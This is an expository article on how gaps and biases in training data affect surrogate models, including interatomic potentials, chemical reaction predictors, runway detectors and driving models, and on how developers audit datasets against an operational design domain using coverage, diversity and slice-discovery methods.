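Materials scientists use interatomic potentials as surrogates for density functional theory (DFT), a slow, approximate form of quantum mechanics. An interatomic potential predicts the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the force on each atom, which is the slope of the energy. A universal potential covers most of the periodic table and is meant to work on materials outside its training set.

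Much of the training data comes from relaxations, in which a program moves the atoms of a crystal until the forces on them vanish. Most of the recorded arrangements are therefore close to equilibrium. Many properties that designers care about depend on arrangements further from equilibrium. For example, an ion moving through a battery material must squeeze between its neighbours, and the energy at the tightest point determines how fast it moves.

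In *Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning*, Deng, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested three universal potentials on such arrangements. All three mostly underestimated the energies of surfaces and crystal defects. They also underestimated the highest vibration frequency in more than 90% of 229 materials, which means their simulated crystals were too soft. The predicted forces at high energy were systematically smaller than those from DFT in more than 90% of 1,000 compounds from outside the training data.

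On 470 paths for magnesium ions, the best of the three potentials had a mean error of 0.30 electronvolts in the energy barrier, and most errors were underestimates. The rate at which ions cross a barrier depends exponentially on its height, so at room temperature, a barrier that is 0.30 electronvolts too low makes the predicted rate about 100,000 times too high.

Deng and colleagues found that a single additional DFT calculation was enough to remove much of the softening. If a potential predicts 80% of the correct force throughout a material, one correction factor fixes most of the error. One calculation would not have corrected errors that pointed in random directions.

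Later potentials have largely overcome this problem, though the reason is less clear than it first seemed. Deng and colleagues blamed the shortage of high-energy arrangements in the training data. *MP-ALOE* (2025) supports this, reporting that potentials trained on structures away from equilibrium seem to avoid the systematic underestimate. But Kavanagh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Equivariant Foundation Models for Atomistic Simulation*, found that the type of model also matters. The table shows the average predicted force on high-energy arrangements as a percentage of the DFT force, for two types of model and two datasets. The smaller dataset has 1.6 million structures, mostly from relaxations, and the larger has 113 million, including many far from equilibrium.

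| Model | Smaller dataset | Larger dataset |
|---|---|---|
| NequIP, small | – | 86.1% |
| NequIP, large | 96.7% | 97.3% |
| NequIP, extra large | – | 97.9% |
| Allegro, small | – | 95.3% |
| Allegro, large | 92.8% | 96.9% |

A large NequIP model trained on the smaller dataset underestimated forces by only about 3%, while a small one trained on the larger dataset underestimated them by 14%. Skewed data alone cannot explain the small model's error. The model may be too simple to fit both gentle and steep parts of the energy surface, which would make this a case of the averaging trade-off. But its size is not the only possible cause, because it also included only atoms within a shorter distance. For Allegro, changing the data had more effect than changing the model's size.

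The larger dataset helped more with some kinds of novelty than with others. Kavanagh and colleagues found that it greatly improved predictions of thermal conductivity, which depend on forces away from equilibrium. Compared with an intermediate dataset of 10.5 million structures, it improved predictions of the stability of new compounds much less than the increase in size would suggest. Much of the added data was distorted versions of structures already in the dataset, and they conclude that stability predictions need more varied compositions.

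They also attribute errors to the training labels. Errors were highest for compounds of metals such as vanadium, chromium, manganese and iron, at 27 to 48 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom, compared with 19.7 overall. The DFT calculations behind the training data apply a correction to some compounds of these metals but not to others. Earlier research had traced systematic model errors to that inconsistency, which more examples with the same labels would not remove.

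The elements on which models perform poorly also vary from test to test. In *Benchmarking Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials on Elemental Systems*, Tahmasbi, Knüpfer and colleagues (2025) tested five recent potentials on pure elements. Most accurately predicted the volumes of transition metals, the group that includes iron and chromium. Performance varied most on the alkali and alkaline earth metals, such as sodium and calcium.

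### Habits in the chemical record

Much of the skew in records of laboratory chemistry comes from chemists' habits, rather than from a computational procedure as in the potentials' training data. In *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis* (*Nature*, 2019), Jia, Lynch and colleagues examined how chemists choose their experiments. The reactions in the study produce metal oxides with the help of organic molecules called amines, and chemists had used some amines far more than others.

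*Chemists show how bias can crop up in machine learning algorithm results* (2019), a news summary, describes how researchers trained models to find ways of making vanadium borates. A model trained on randomly chosen experiments did better than one trained on experiments that people had chosen, even though the human-chosen datasets were larger, according to Chemistry World. In a passage from the Chemistry World article, reprinted by SwissCognitive as *Human biases cause problems for machines trying to learn chemistry* (2019), one of the researchers said that the unpopular amines worked just as well as the popular ones. He also said that the model trained on random experiments was better at predicting reactions with reagents it had not seen.

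The popular amines were therefore common in the data for reasons that had little to do with chemistry. Published records also omit most failures. *Rolling the dice again*, a retrospective on the study, points out that a model trained almost entirely on successful reactions cannot predict which conditions will fail.

These experiments covered a narrow branch of chemistry, but later work has found similar problems in much larger records. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes a 2022 study of four types of reaction in Reaxys, a database of published chemistry. The researchers had between 37,000 and 190,000 reactions of each type but could not train a useful model for any of them. Average errors were at least 15%, compared with about 5% for models trained on systematically varied experiments.

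Almost 45,000 of the 75,600 recorded reactions of one type used the same reagent. When the researchers introduced the same skew into other training data, the error rose by about 30%. This is better evidence that the skew causes errors than a comparison between two databases, which may differ in many ways. A few thousand varied examples improved predictions substantially.

Chemists' publishing habits also inflate test scores. They often publish series of closely related reactions, and a random split puts members of one series in both the training and test sets. *Challenging reaction prediction models to generalize to novel chemistry* (2025) compared ways of splitting a large database drawn from patents. Accuracy was about 10% lower when the split kept each author's reactions in the same set, which is closer to how a chemist would use the model. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis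 From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) traces the underlying problem to patents recording what people chose to disclose, with many successes and few failures.

Newer benchmarks have the same problem. *CompleteRXN* (2026), which tests whether models can fill in missing parts of recorded reactions, reports that its data under-represent rare and unconventional ones. High scores on it are therefore weak evidence that a model can handle unusual chemistry.

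### Which kinds of novelty hurt?

The airfoil studies and AeroZoo seem to give conflicting results on new shapes. One surrogate's drag error was nearly four times its usual level on airfoils produced by optimisers, although such airfoils would look ordinary to most people. In AeroZoo, leaving the blobs out of training had almost no effect, even though they look unlike anything in the other six families.

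The results differ partly because the studies measure different things. AeroZoo's headline error of 8.2% is an average for velocity over the whole enclosure, which is too coarse to show small effects of shape, while the airfoil studies measure drag in ten-thousandths. AeroZoo's flows are also too slow to have shocks, whereas near the speed of sound a slight change in an airfoil's curve can move a shock and change the drag considerably. Finally, AeroZoo's training data contain a much wider range of shapes.

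Models therefore seem to lose little accuracy on a new design when it combines effects already in the training data, as a blob in a familiar box does. They lose much more when the design's performance depends on an effect that the data barely show, such as two air streams meeting or an ion squeezing past its neighbours. In a third case, the unpopular amines were scarce in the records but no harder to use, so chemists could fill the gap by running more varied experiments.

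How hard a gap is to fix depends on the kind of error as well as how unfamiliar the case is. The early potentials were too soft in nearly every material, so one extra calculation could correct much of the error. But no single correction factor would turn the flow from one inlet into the flow from two. Engineers would need either examples with two inlets or a solver that can finish the calculation, and in the airfoil results some cases were still badly wrong even with the solver.

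## Can simulation fill the gaps in the data?

Simulated data can make a model much more accurate in a real condition missing from its recordings, if the simulator reproduces what matters in that condition. In one test on photographs of runways at night, simulated data nearly tripled a detector's score. But simulated datasets also have gaps, because people choose which conditions to simulate, the software leaves out some effects, and some runs crash or never finish. These gaps are easy to overlook because a simulator can produce as many examples as anyone wants.

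### Choices and omissions

*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt a public dataset for training systems that find the runway in the view from a landing aircraft. The simulated images in the 2023 version all came from Google Earth and showed only single-runway airports, so a detector trained on that version had no examples for learning to tell neighbouring runways apart. Airports with two or more runways handle 80% of commercial air traffic.

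The new version includes airports with several runways and takes images from five sources. Three are virtual globes (Google Earth, Bing Maps and ArcGIS), which lay satellite pictures over a model of the terrain. They cannot show clouds or changing weather, and they offer little support for night scenes. The other two, X-Plane and Microsoft's Flight Simulator, can show both weather and night scenes. Bougacha and colleagues used good weather in all five to keep the sources comparable, so the dataset leaves out the bad weather that the two simulators could have shown.

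They also began with the 300 busiest airports and dropped 40 whose satellite imagery was too poor. They planned 30 images of each runway from each source, or nearly 150,000 in all, but kept about 110,000. They rejected roughly two fifths of the Bing Maps images and about an eighth of those from Flight Simulator. In some of the rejected images, the camera was inside a hillside or below the ground. This presumably happened more often at airports near hills, in which case the dataset under-represents approaches over difficult terrain.

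Labels on simulated images are not perfect either. The same coordinates can mark points a few metres apart in different image sources, which is enough to make a runway corner's label useless. Bougacha and colleagues had to work out separate coordinates for every runway in each source, using overhead pictures of the stripes at the runway's end.

The range of aircraft positions is another choice. The dataset's operational design domain covers the approach from 6,000 to 280 metres before the runway, within set limits on direction, height and tilt. Bougacha and colleagues tested what happens just beyond those limits. They trained one detector to find only runways for which the aircraft was within the limits, and another to also find runways for which the aircraft was up to twice as far out. The table gives average precision out of 100.

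| | Trained within limits | Trained beyond limits |
|---|---|---|
| Score on runways within limits | 69.7 | 62.7 |
| Score on all runways | 65.0 | 69.4 |
| Runways beyond limits that it found | 57% | 95% |

The drop from 69.7 to 62.7 comes mostly from the scoring, which counts every runway detected beyond the limits as a false alarm. With a score that does not penalize those detections, the two detectors are almost level, at 68.8 and 69.8. The wider range therefore did little harm to overall performance, and it greatly improved detection near the edge of the domain, where an aircraft may well stray.

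### Runs that never finish

A simulation that crashes adds no example to the data, and crashes are rarely random. The production record of AeroZoo, the collection of simulated airflows from the engineering tests, shows where they occurred. Sharpe and colleagues planned 4,360 cases and completed 3,815. Of the rest, 208 failed checks and 337 ran out of time.

Of the 337 cases that timed out, 230 were in the highest of five ranges of Reynolds number, each covering a factor of ten. The plan divided cases equally among the ranges, so about a quarter of those in the top range timed out, compared with about 3% elsewhere. Timeouts removed 167 of the 617 planned cases in which solid walls closely surround the object, the type with the most cells to compute. In ducts, the most common problem was failed checks, which affected 121 of the 438 planned cases.

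The completed flows then had to pass a stability test. Many flows never become steady, so Sharpe and colleagues averaged each one over time and compared the first half of the averaging period with the second. The main benchmark includes only flows whose two averages nearly agree. In five of the eight kinds of enclosure, 88 to 94% of the completed cases passed. Only 30% passed in crossflow boxes, where air enters through one face and leaves through an adjacent one. These boxes made up 14.4% of the planned cases but only about 6% of the main benchmark.

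The benchmark's average error describes flows that settle, and most crossflow cases do not. Only a full simulation can show an engineer whether the flow in a new crossflow design will settle, and so whether the average error applies to it. The public release still includes the unstable flows, so developers can train and test on them separately.

Sharpe and colleagues also list every failed case and did not replace any. If they had kept drawing new random cases until 4,360 had finished, the collection would have looked complete but still under-represented the hardest cases. The top Reynolds range, for example, would have made up at most about 17% of the cases instead of 20%. Nobody could have discovered this from the finished files without knowing the plan.

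### One simulator or five?

Combining several simulators might help if each one omits different things. To find out, Bougacha and colleagues trained eleven copies of a detector: one on each of the five image sources, one on each combination of four, and one on all five. They tested all the copies on simulated images of airports that had not appeared in training.

The detector trained on all five sources had the best average score, and leaving out any source lowered the average. However, the detector trained without Google Earth did best on images from Flight Simulator. Among the detectors trained on one source, Google Earth's did best and X-Plane's clearly did worst, performing well on X-Plane images but poorly on every other kind. Detectors trained on ArcGIS or Bing Maps, which both show flat satellite pictures, did well on images from the other source but worse on images from the flight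 simulators.

The detector trained on all five sources may have done better partly because it had more training images. It had roughly four to six times as many as the detectors trained on a single source, although many were the same views rendered differently. A comparison with equal numbers of images would separate the effect of quantity from the effect of combining sources.

The larger limitation is that every test image was simulated. A detector that does well on five simulators has learned to ignore the differences among them, but all five omit bad weather, and they may share other inaccuracies that nobody has noticed.

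### Real runways at night

In *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025) tested simulated images against real ones. For training, they had 1,000 real photographs taken by day from an aircraft landing at 19 US airports. They added 10,000 images of 199 airports simulated in X-Plane, half by day and half at night. They tested on 400 real photographs from eight other airports, 200 taken by day and 200 at night.

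Night is a demanding test because the runway has the same shape but looks almost completely different, with mainly an outline of lights visible instead of tarmac and painted markings. The table shows average precision, again out of 100.

| Training images | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 real | 58.6 | 15.2 |
| 10,000 simulated | 57.6 | 43.2 |
| Both, mixed at random | 66.8 | 43.4 |
| Both, with feature alignment | 67.5 | 43.8 |

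The gain on real night photographs is large. The detector trained only on real images often found no runway in them. Adding the real daytime photographs to the simulated images raised the day score by nine points but had almost no effect at night, so nearly all of the night improvement came from the simulated images.

It is less clear which simulated images caused the improvement. They differed from the photographs in time of day, but there were also ten times as many of them, from ten times as many airports. Chigot and colleagues also trained detectors without simulated night images, but they report only those detectors' daytime scores. The best of them, trained on real photographs and simulated daytime images, scored 65.3, less than seven points more than with real photographs alone. The improvement at night was 28 points, so the simulated night images probably account for most of it, but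 confirming this would require the night score of a detector trained without them.

The night score also remained 23 points below the day score. Either X-Plane's nights differ from real ones or real nights are harder, and the experiment cannot show which. Training a detector on real night photographs and testing it on new ones, as Park and D'Amico did with the satellite, would help answer this.

Feature alignment, in the last row, is meant to close the simulation gap during training by adding a penalty when the network's internal representations of real and simulated runways differ. It helped by less than one point here, which could easily be chance.

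X-Plane did surprisingly well in this study, given its poor results in the LARD comparison. When the training images were all daytime scenes, a detector trained only on X-Plane scored 59.0 on real daytime photographs, slightly more than the one trained on real photographs. Chigot and colleagues suspect that earlier training on ordinary photographs had already prepared the network for real images. The two studies used different detectors and image sets, so their results do not contradict each other. Still, a team that chose its simulator by how well detectors trained on it performed on images from other simulators would have rejected X-Plane.

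### Domain randomisation

X-Plane is designed to look realistic, whereas domain randomisation gives up realism for variety. Developers vary the lighting, textures, colours or physical properties of a simulation far more than these vary in reality, in the hope that the model will treat the real world as one more variation. The changes that Park and D'Amico made to their rendered satellites followed the same principle.

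The drawbacks of varying a property depend on whether it affects the correct answer. The colour of the fields around an airport doesn't affect where the runway is, so a detector can learn to ignore it. In that case, varying the property mainly requires extra training and a network large enough to handle the variety.

A property that does affect the answer is more expensive to vary. Suppose a spacecraft must change its speed by one metre per second, and the controller has to choose the length of the burn in advance. Let *k* be the thrust as a multiple of its nominal value. A burn of length *u*, also relative to nominal, changes the speed by *ku*. If training varies *k* evenly around 1, the burn with the lowest mean squared error is

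*u* = (mean of *k*) / (mean of *k*²)

This is always less than 1, because long burns cause large errors when the thrust is high. The table compares a controller trained this way with one trained only at nominal thrust, for which *u* = 1. The typical error is the root mean square error over the whole range.

| Thrust varies by | Randomised: burn | Randomised: error at nominal thrust | Randomised: typical error | Nominal training: typical error |
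|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±20% | 0.987 | 1.3% | 11.5% | 11.5% |
| ±50% | 0.923 | 7.7% | 27.7% | 28.9% |
| ±80% | 0.824 | 17.6% | 41.9% | 46.2% |

At ±50%, randomisation makes the controller nearly 8% wrong at the nominal thrust and barely improves its accuracy overall. The controller lacks an input it needs, as in the earlier example of the two slopes. If the spacecraft can measure its own acceleration and stop the burn at the right moment, it can handle every thrust in the range without compromise. Randomising *k* is then useful because it forces the controller to learn to use the measurement.

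The general racing policy that Green and colleagues trained could fly new tracks, but it was slower on a given track than a policy trained only for that track. A team should therefore measure what it can and randomise the rest. If it knows the real thrust to within 5%, training across a range of ±80% only adds error.

### Simulating rare failures

Developers also use simulators to estimate how often a system will fail. The obvious method is to draw conditions at random, with the frequencies they have in use, and count the failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the relative error of the estimate after *N* runs is about

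1/√(*Np*)

An error of 10% requires an *Np* of 100, or about 100 failures. At a failure rate of one in a million, that takes about 100 million runs, or more than three years on one simulator at one second per run.

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by drawing dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then correcting for it. If *f*(*x*) is the probability density of condition *x* in use and *q*(*x*) is its density in the simulations, the estimated failure rate is

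*p̂* = (1/*N*) × Σ *I*(*xᵢ*) *f*(*xᵢ*)/*q*(*xᵢ*)

where *I*(*xᵢ*) is 1 if run *i* fails and 0 if it does not. A failure in a condition that the simulations drew a thousand times too often counts as a thousandth of a failure.

For example, suppose that the strength of a sideways gust follows a bell curve centred on zero, with positive values for gusts from the right. A landing fails if the gust is more than 4.75 standard deviations above zero, which happens about once in a million landings. The developers sample from a bell curve of the same width centred on 4.75 standard deviations. Half of their runs now fail, and each failed run counts as at most 1/80,000 of a failure. About 540 of these runs give the same precision as 100 million runs sampled from the original curve.

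The reduction in runs depends on knowing where the failures are. If equally strong gusts from the left also cause failures, the true rate is two in a million. The simulations would almost never include such a gust, so the estimate would still be one in a million, with the same estimated error of 10%, even though the true rate is twice as high. Developers can guard against this by sampling some conditions from elsewhere in the range, but this requires more runs.

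The estimate also depends on *f*, which has to come from real records. If gusts vary 10% more than the developers believe, failures are nearly eight times as common as they calculate, and running more simulated landings would not reveal the error. Discarding runs in which the simulation crashes can cause a similar underestimate, because the gusts that make a landing fail may also make the simulation crash.

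### Generated driving scenes

Road driving has the same shortage of rare events, despite enormous amounts of video. *Cosmos 3* (2026) states that recorded driving oversamples ordinary cruising and undersamples the dangerous interactions that matter most. It describes a simulated dataset focused on situations that are rare or hard to film, including emergency vehicles, cars cutting in, poor visibility and pedestrians on unusual paths. A language model turns a written request into a simulated world, and the software renders many variations of it. Each scenario takes little effort to produce, but someone still has to think of requesting it.

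Other developers use generative models, which learn to produce video from recorded examples. *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (2025) acknowledges that such models often struggle to produce extreme weather or accidents convincingly, because those events are scarce in their training data too. Its developers tried to reduce the problem by further training a general video model on 20,000 hours of driving footage, balanced to include more unusual conditions.

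A generator can still add information if it has learned from a wider range of images than the driving model has. *FrozenDrive* (2026) uses Stable Diffusion, a general-purpose image generator, to turn ordinary driving scenes into night or rain. It divides nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, into night, rain and normal weather, then trains a driving model on the normal scenes, with some converted to the missing condition.

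At night, this model detected objects and mapped the road better than models trained on unaltered scenes, on scenes changed by hand-written filters, or on the output of two other generators. Its planned paths also had significantly lower errors. The advantage over the filters matters because a filter can darken a picture but isn't based on examples of how headlamps look on a wet road. Stable Diffusion presumably learned what night looks like from the many pictures it was trained on. The unaltered scenes included none at night, so a team that already has night scenes would probably gain less.

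*M4World* (2026) deals with a much narrower gap, trucks carrying trees. Its developers adapted a driving-video generator using a few real clips of such trucks, then generated 500 more and added them to 50,000 real clips, an increase of 1%. They report that a detector trained with the added clips found 69.7% of the trucks, substantially more than before, while its average precision on ordinary traffic stayed about the same at 66.8%. The developers already knew about this failure and had real clips of it, which makes it an easier problem than an accident nobody has foreseen.

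Making scenes more dangerous is harder to get right. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026), a survey, discusses a method that uses a measure of danger to steer a generator towards hazardous situations. The easiest way to raise that measure may be to produce something impossible, such as a car that jumps sideways. A driving model could learn to avoid such cars without becoming any safer on the road. The survey also notes that researchers still lack standard ways to measure how realistic these scenes are, how well they cover rare events, or how they affect safety when the model is driving.

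### Testing on real examples

The night results for runways and for driving are the best evidence that simulated data can help in real rare conditions. In both cases, the added images contained information that the recordings lacked. X-Plane's designers knew how airports light their runways, and Stable Diffusion had trained on pictures from outside the driving collection. A generator trained only on the same daytime drives as the detector could not have learned what night looks like.

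The LARD comparison supports only the conclusion that more varied simulation helps on other simulations. It may also help on real approaches, but a higher score in simulation cannot establish that, just as good results on rendered satellites did not guarantee good results on photographs.

Teams with only a few real examples of a rare condition have to decide whether to use them for training or testing. Adding 200 photographs to a training set of many thousands may do little, but testing on them can show whether the simulated images helped. Chigot and colleagues used all 200 of their real night photographs for testing, and could not have shown that their simulator helped without them.

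Recall measured on a very small test set is imprecise. If a detector finds 14 of 20 real trucks, its recall is 70%, but the standard error is about 10 percentage points, so an apparent improvement from 60% to 70% could easily be luck. With 200 real trucks, the standard error would be about three points. Simulating more trucks would not reduce it, because the uncertainty is about recall on real trucks.

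## How can missing conditions be found before deployment?

Developers can find many missing conditions before deployment by comparing the dataset with a list of the conditions in which the system must work. A full audit has five steps:

1. State the operational design domain as parameters that someone can measure.
2. Record the value of every parameter for each example.
3. Count the examples in each range of values and each combination of ranges.
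4. Search the model's errors for weak categories that nobody has named.
5. Trace each gap to its cause in the collection of the data.

The first three steps don't require a trained model, so a team can take them while it is still cheap to collect something else.

### A landing in six numbers

*How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies most of this procedure to LARD, the runway dataset that LARD 2.0 later rebuilt. The paper's proposed system estimates an aircraft's position partly from a camera in its nose. The dataset is for the neural network that finds the runway in the camera image. A second stage then locates the runway's four corners, and conventional geometry uses them to estimate the position.

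They described the approach with six parameters:

| Parameter | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Along-track distance | Distance along the centreline to the aiming point | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles |
| Vertical path angle | Steepness of the line to the aiming point | −3.8° to −2.2° |
| Lateral path angle | Sideways angle from the centreline | −4° to 4° |
| Yaw | Heading relative to the runway | −10° to 10° |
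| Pitch | Tilt of the nose up or down | −8° to 0° |
| Roll | Tilt to one side | −10° to 10° |

Defining the limits with numbers makes contradictions easier to find. The aiming point is 300 metres past the start of the runway, so at the lower limit of 0.08 nautical miles (about 150 metres) the start of the runway would be behind the camera, but the domain requires the whole runway to be visible. Either the distance is measured to a different point or the limit is too low, and a team would want to settle that before generating any images.

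Lighting and weather are harder to express this way. Cappi and colleagues suggest translating them into image properties such as brightness and contrast. This loses information, because dusk and heavy cloud can produce equally dark images.

They also sorted the features of an image by how much each should matter. A detector needs the runway's shape and main markings. Tyre marks and the control tower may help it, but it has to work without them. The colour of the surrounding land should make no difference. Developers still have to vary and record such irrelevant features, because otherwise they can't tell whether the model depends on them.

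Cappi and colleagues then narrowed the domain. They limited it to airports with standard stripes at the start of the runway, and to approaches towards a single, fully visible runway. They later limited it to clear daylight because Google Earth Studio, their image source, offered no bad weather and no realistic night. (An extension using Microsoft's Flight Simulator made that last limit unnecessary.)

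Narrowing the design domain, the set of conditions the system is designed for, removes a gap from the coverage assessment without adding any images to the dataset. This is legitimate if the aircraft switches the system off outside that domain, but pilots will still have to land at night and in rain. ISO 34503, a standard for automated driving, uses a separate term, "target operational domain", for all the conditions a vehicle may meet in the real world. A dataset can cover the design domain completely and still miss much of the target domain.

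### The draft aviation standard

The procedure follows the researchers' interpretation of ED-324/ARP6983, a draft standard for aviation systems that use machine learning, which SAE International is writing with EUROCAE, a European standards body for civil aviation equipment. According to Cappi and colleagues, the draft requires developers to attach data quality requirements to each parameter of the domain. The study uses four requirements: the source must suit the purpose, the data must cover the domain, each parameter must have the specified distribution, and the labels must be accurate. Under the draft, developers should also be able to trace every part of the domain to some data and every image back to some part of the domain.

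The standard is still a draft, although Cappi and colleagues expected in 2024 that it would be published soon. A committee presentation, SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), reported about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and a target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed the standard as under development, and the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, gives a target of 31 December 2026. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's first proposed AI rules are also unfinished, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

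According to the 2025 presentation, the first version will cover only supervised models that do not keep learning in use, and only up to assurance level C, which excludes functions whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. It would therefore probably not cover a system that lands an airliner unaided.

### Records for every example

Simulated images come with exact values for all six parameters, because the software needs them to place the camera. Real images often lack exact values for some of them. LARD's real images came from YouTube landing videos, which don't give the distance to the runway, so Cappi and colleagues used the time left before landing instead. This works if all the aircraft approach at similar speeds. Thirty seconds before landing, an aircraft flying at 70 metres per second is 2.1 km away, while a light aircraft flying at 35 metres per second is half as far away.

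Auditors need much information that the images don't contain. A datasheet describes a whole dataset, including who collected it, when, where, why and with what equipment. An audit also needs a collection record for each example, because a datasheet that mentions "five airports in winter" does not identify the images with snow. The most valuable entries are those that nobody could reconstruct from the finished files, such as the original plan and the rejected examples. AeroZoo's list of failed simulations is a good model for these entries.

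DataEval includes tools that work from such records. One measures diversity, or how evenly the examples are spread over the values of a parameter. If *pᵢ* is the share of examples with value *i*, and *N* is the number of different values, the default score is

diversity = (1/Σ*pᵢ*² − 1) / (*N* − 1)

The score is 1 for an even spread and 0 if every example has the same value. A dataset with 98% day images and 2% night images scores 0.04, and one with an 80:20 split scores 0.47. But *N* includes only values that appear in the data, so a dataset divided equally among dawn, noon and dusk would score 1 even with no night images.

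Another tool measures balance, or how well a recorded condition *M* predicts the label *Y*. It starts from the mutual information,

*I*(*Y*; *M*) = Σ *P*(*y*, *m*) log[*P*(*y*, *m*) / (*P*(*y*)*P*(*m*))]

where the sum runs over all combinations of label and condition. For categories, the tool divides this by the smaller of the two entropies, which measure how uncertain *Y* and *M* are separately. The result is 0 if the condition and the label are independent and 1 if one of them determines the other. For example, suppose a dataset has equal numbers of trucks and cars, and that 90% of the trucks but only 10% of the cars are in snow. The score is then 0.53. A high score means that a shortcut is available, but not that a model has learned it.

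The same calculation can compare two conditions with each other. It would show, for instance, that nearly all the snow images came from one airport.

### Counting combinations

Covering every combination of conditions is rarely possible. If a team divides each of the six landing parameters into ten ranges, there are one million (10⁶) possible combinations, or cells. The roughly 110,000 images in LARD 2.0 could fill at most 11% of them. If the team sampled images uniformly at random across the cells, it would need nearly 14 million images to reduce the expected number of empty cells to one. Adding a seventh parameter with ten values, such as the type of weather, would raise the number of cells to ten million.

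Covering every pair of ranges is much easier. There are 15 ways to choose two of the six parameters, and each choice has 10 × 10 cells, which makes 1,500 cells in all. Every image fills 15 of them, one for each pair of parameters. With careful planning, 121 images can fill all 1,500 cells, and 1,000 random images would do so more than 90% of the time. A seventh parameter would raise the number of cells only to 2,100.

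| Parameters combined | Cells |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60 |
| 2 | 1,500 |
| 3 | 20,000 |
| 4 | 150,000 |
| 5 | 600,000 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 |

Pairwise coverage misses gaps that involve three or more conditions at once. The four images below include every possible pair of values:

| Image | Time | Runway surface | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Dry | Near |
| 2 | Day | Wet | Far |
| 3 | Night | Dry | Far |
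| 4 | Night | Wet | Near |

None of the images shows a distant, wet runway at night. If reflections from a wet surface confuse the detector only at long range in the dark, counting the images for each pair of conditions won't reveal the problem. *HiBug2* (2025) introduces a tool that searches for categories where a model performs poorly. It is about 115 times as fast as listing every combination for categories defined by three attributes, and about 510 times as fast for four. Even a faster search can't measure the model's error on a combination that has no images.

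The choice of ranges can hide gaps too. The nearest of ten equal distance ranges runs from 0.08 to 0.37 nautical miles, and the same marking looks more than four times as large at the near end as at the far end. Yet images from the far end alone would be enough to count the range as covered. This matters for LARD because Cappi and colleagues found few images in which the runway looks large, and warned that the shortage might bias training for the last part of the approach.

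They checked most of the distributions by comparing the training set with the test set, which they treated as a faithful representation of the domain. The two sets matched well, but the simulated images in both came from the same software, so the comparison is unlikely to reveal conditions missing from both.

### Distance from the training data

Counting works only for parameters that someone has chosen. Novelty distance, a broader measure, is how far an input is from its nearest neighbours in the training data. Software turns each example into a list of numbers, called its representation, then measures the distance between lists. For images, the numbers usually come from a pretrained neural network, and the list is called an embedding.

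The choice of representation can change which conditions look most novel. Suppose two new approaches each differ from the closest training image in one parameter, the first by 100 metres of distance and the second by 10° of roll. In raw units, the first looks ten times as novel. As a percentage of each parameter's range in the domain, the first differs by 2% and the second by 50%. Similarly, the optimisers' airfoils were far from the training data in shape but not in speed or angle.

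An embedding involves the same choice, but less visibly. A network that has learned to recognise places in any light may put day and night images of a runway close together, so a night image would not look novel even if the training data contained no night images. DataEval warns that with a weak or unsuitable network, coverage scores reflect the network's limitations instead of the data. Developers can test for this by checking whether the embedding separates pairs of images that show the same view but differ in one important condition.

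DataEval uses distance to find isolated examples in two ways. The simpler method calls an example uncovered if fewer than *k* others lie within a radius of

*r* = (1/√π) × [2*k* Γ(*d*/2 + 1) / *n*]^(1/*d*)

where *n* is the number of examples, *d* is the number of dimensions in the embedding, and Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. A ball of this radius has a volume of 2*k*/*n*, so it would hold about 2*k* examples if they were spread evenly through a cube with sides of length 1. With 10,000 examples and *k* = 20, the radius is 0.04 in two dimensions, 0.30 in six and 2.7 in 128. The last figure is longer than the sides of the cube, so it no longer describes a small neighbourhood.

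The other method ranks examples by distance to their *k*-th nearest neighbour and flags a chosen percentage with the largest distances. It adapts to the data, but a 1% threshold will flag 1% of even a perfectly covered dataset.

Both methods examine only the examples in the dataset. If it has no night images, there are none to flag. To detect a missing condition, developers need images from outside the dataset, such as unlabelled ones from a trial flight. They can then measure how far each image is from the training set. As AeroZoo's blobs showed, a large distance is a reason to test the model on such images, but it does not prove that the model will fail.

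### Weak categories that nobody named

Automatic slice discovery starts from the model's errors. The software embeds a set of labelled examples, groups them so that similar errors fall together, and describes each group in words. A person then decides whether a description such as "runways partly covered by snow" identifies a real weakness.

Domino is a widely used method of this kind. As *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) describes it, Domino embeds the images with a separate pretrained network, reduces the number of dimensions, and clusters the images using both the embeddings and the model's predictions. *AIA²* (2026) explains why it uses both. Clustering on content alone would produce a group of snowy airports whether or not the model failed there. Clustering on predictions alone might mix runways the model missed in snow with runways it missed in glare.

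Describing the groups is less reliable. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) points out that most methods get their descriptions from a separate language model, which has no access to how the failing model reached its answer. If a group's images all show snow, the description may name snow even though low sun caused the errors. The paper's own method works only on models that first predict a list of named concepts and then use those to predict the answer. It changes one concept at a time and measures the effect, so the explanation comes from the model itself but can include only concepts on the list. The method also ranks the groups, because some contain only scattered errors with no common cause.

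Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, tested a method that starts with descriptions of conditions in which a detector might fail, such as "bicycle at night". Language models generate these descriptions, partly from general knowledge and partly from captions of the images. Another model scores how well each object fits the condition. The software keeps the condition if errors become more frequent as the fit improves.

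For the test, computer-vision researchers studied errors on about 12,000 images and defined 42 weak categories, half for detecting objects and half for outlining them. Annotators spent 1,500 hours matching examples to these categories. In detection, about seven in ten of the method's ten highest-ranked examples belonged to the intended category, a precision of 0.73 compared with 0.63 for the baseline.

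The 27% false-find figure refers to examples wrongly placed in a category, not to reported weaknesses that did not exist. The test was easier than a real audit because the researchers replaced a model's output with the correct answer wherever it made an error outside the 42 categories. This removed the scattered errors that can form misleading groups.

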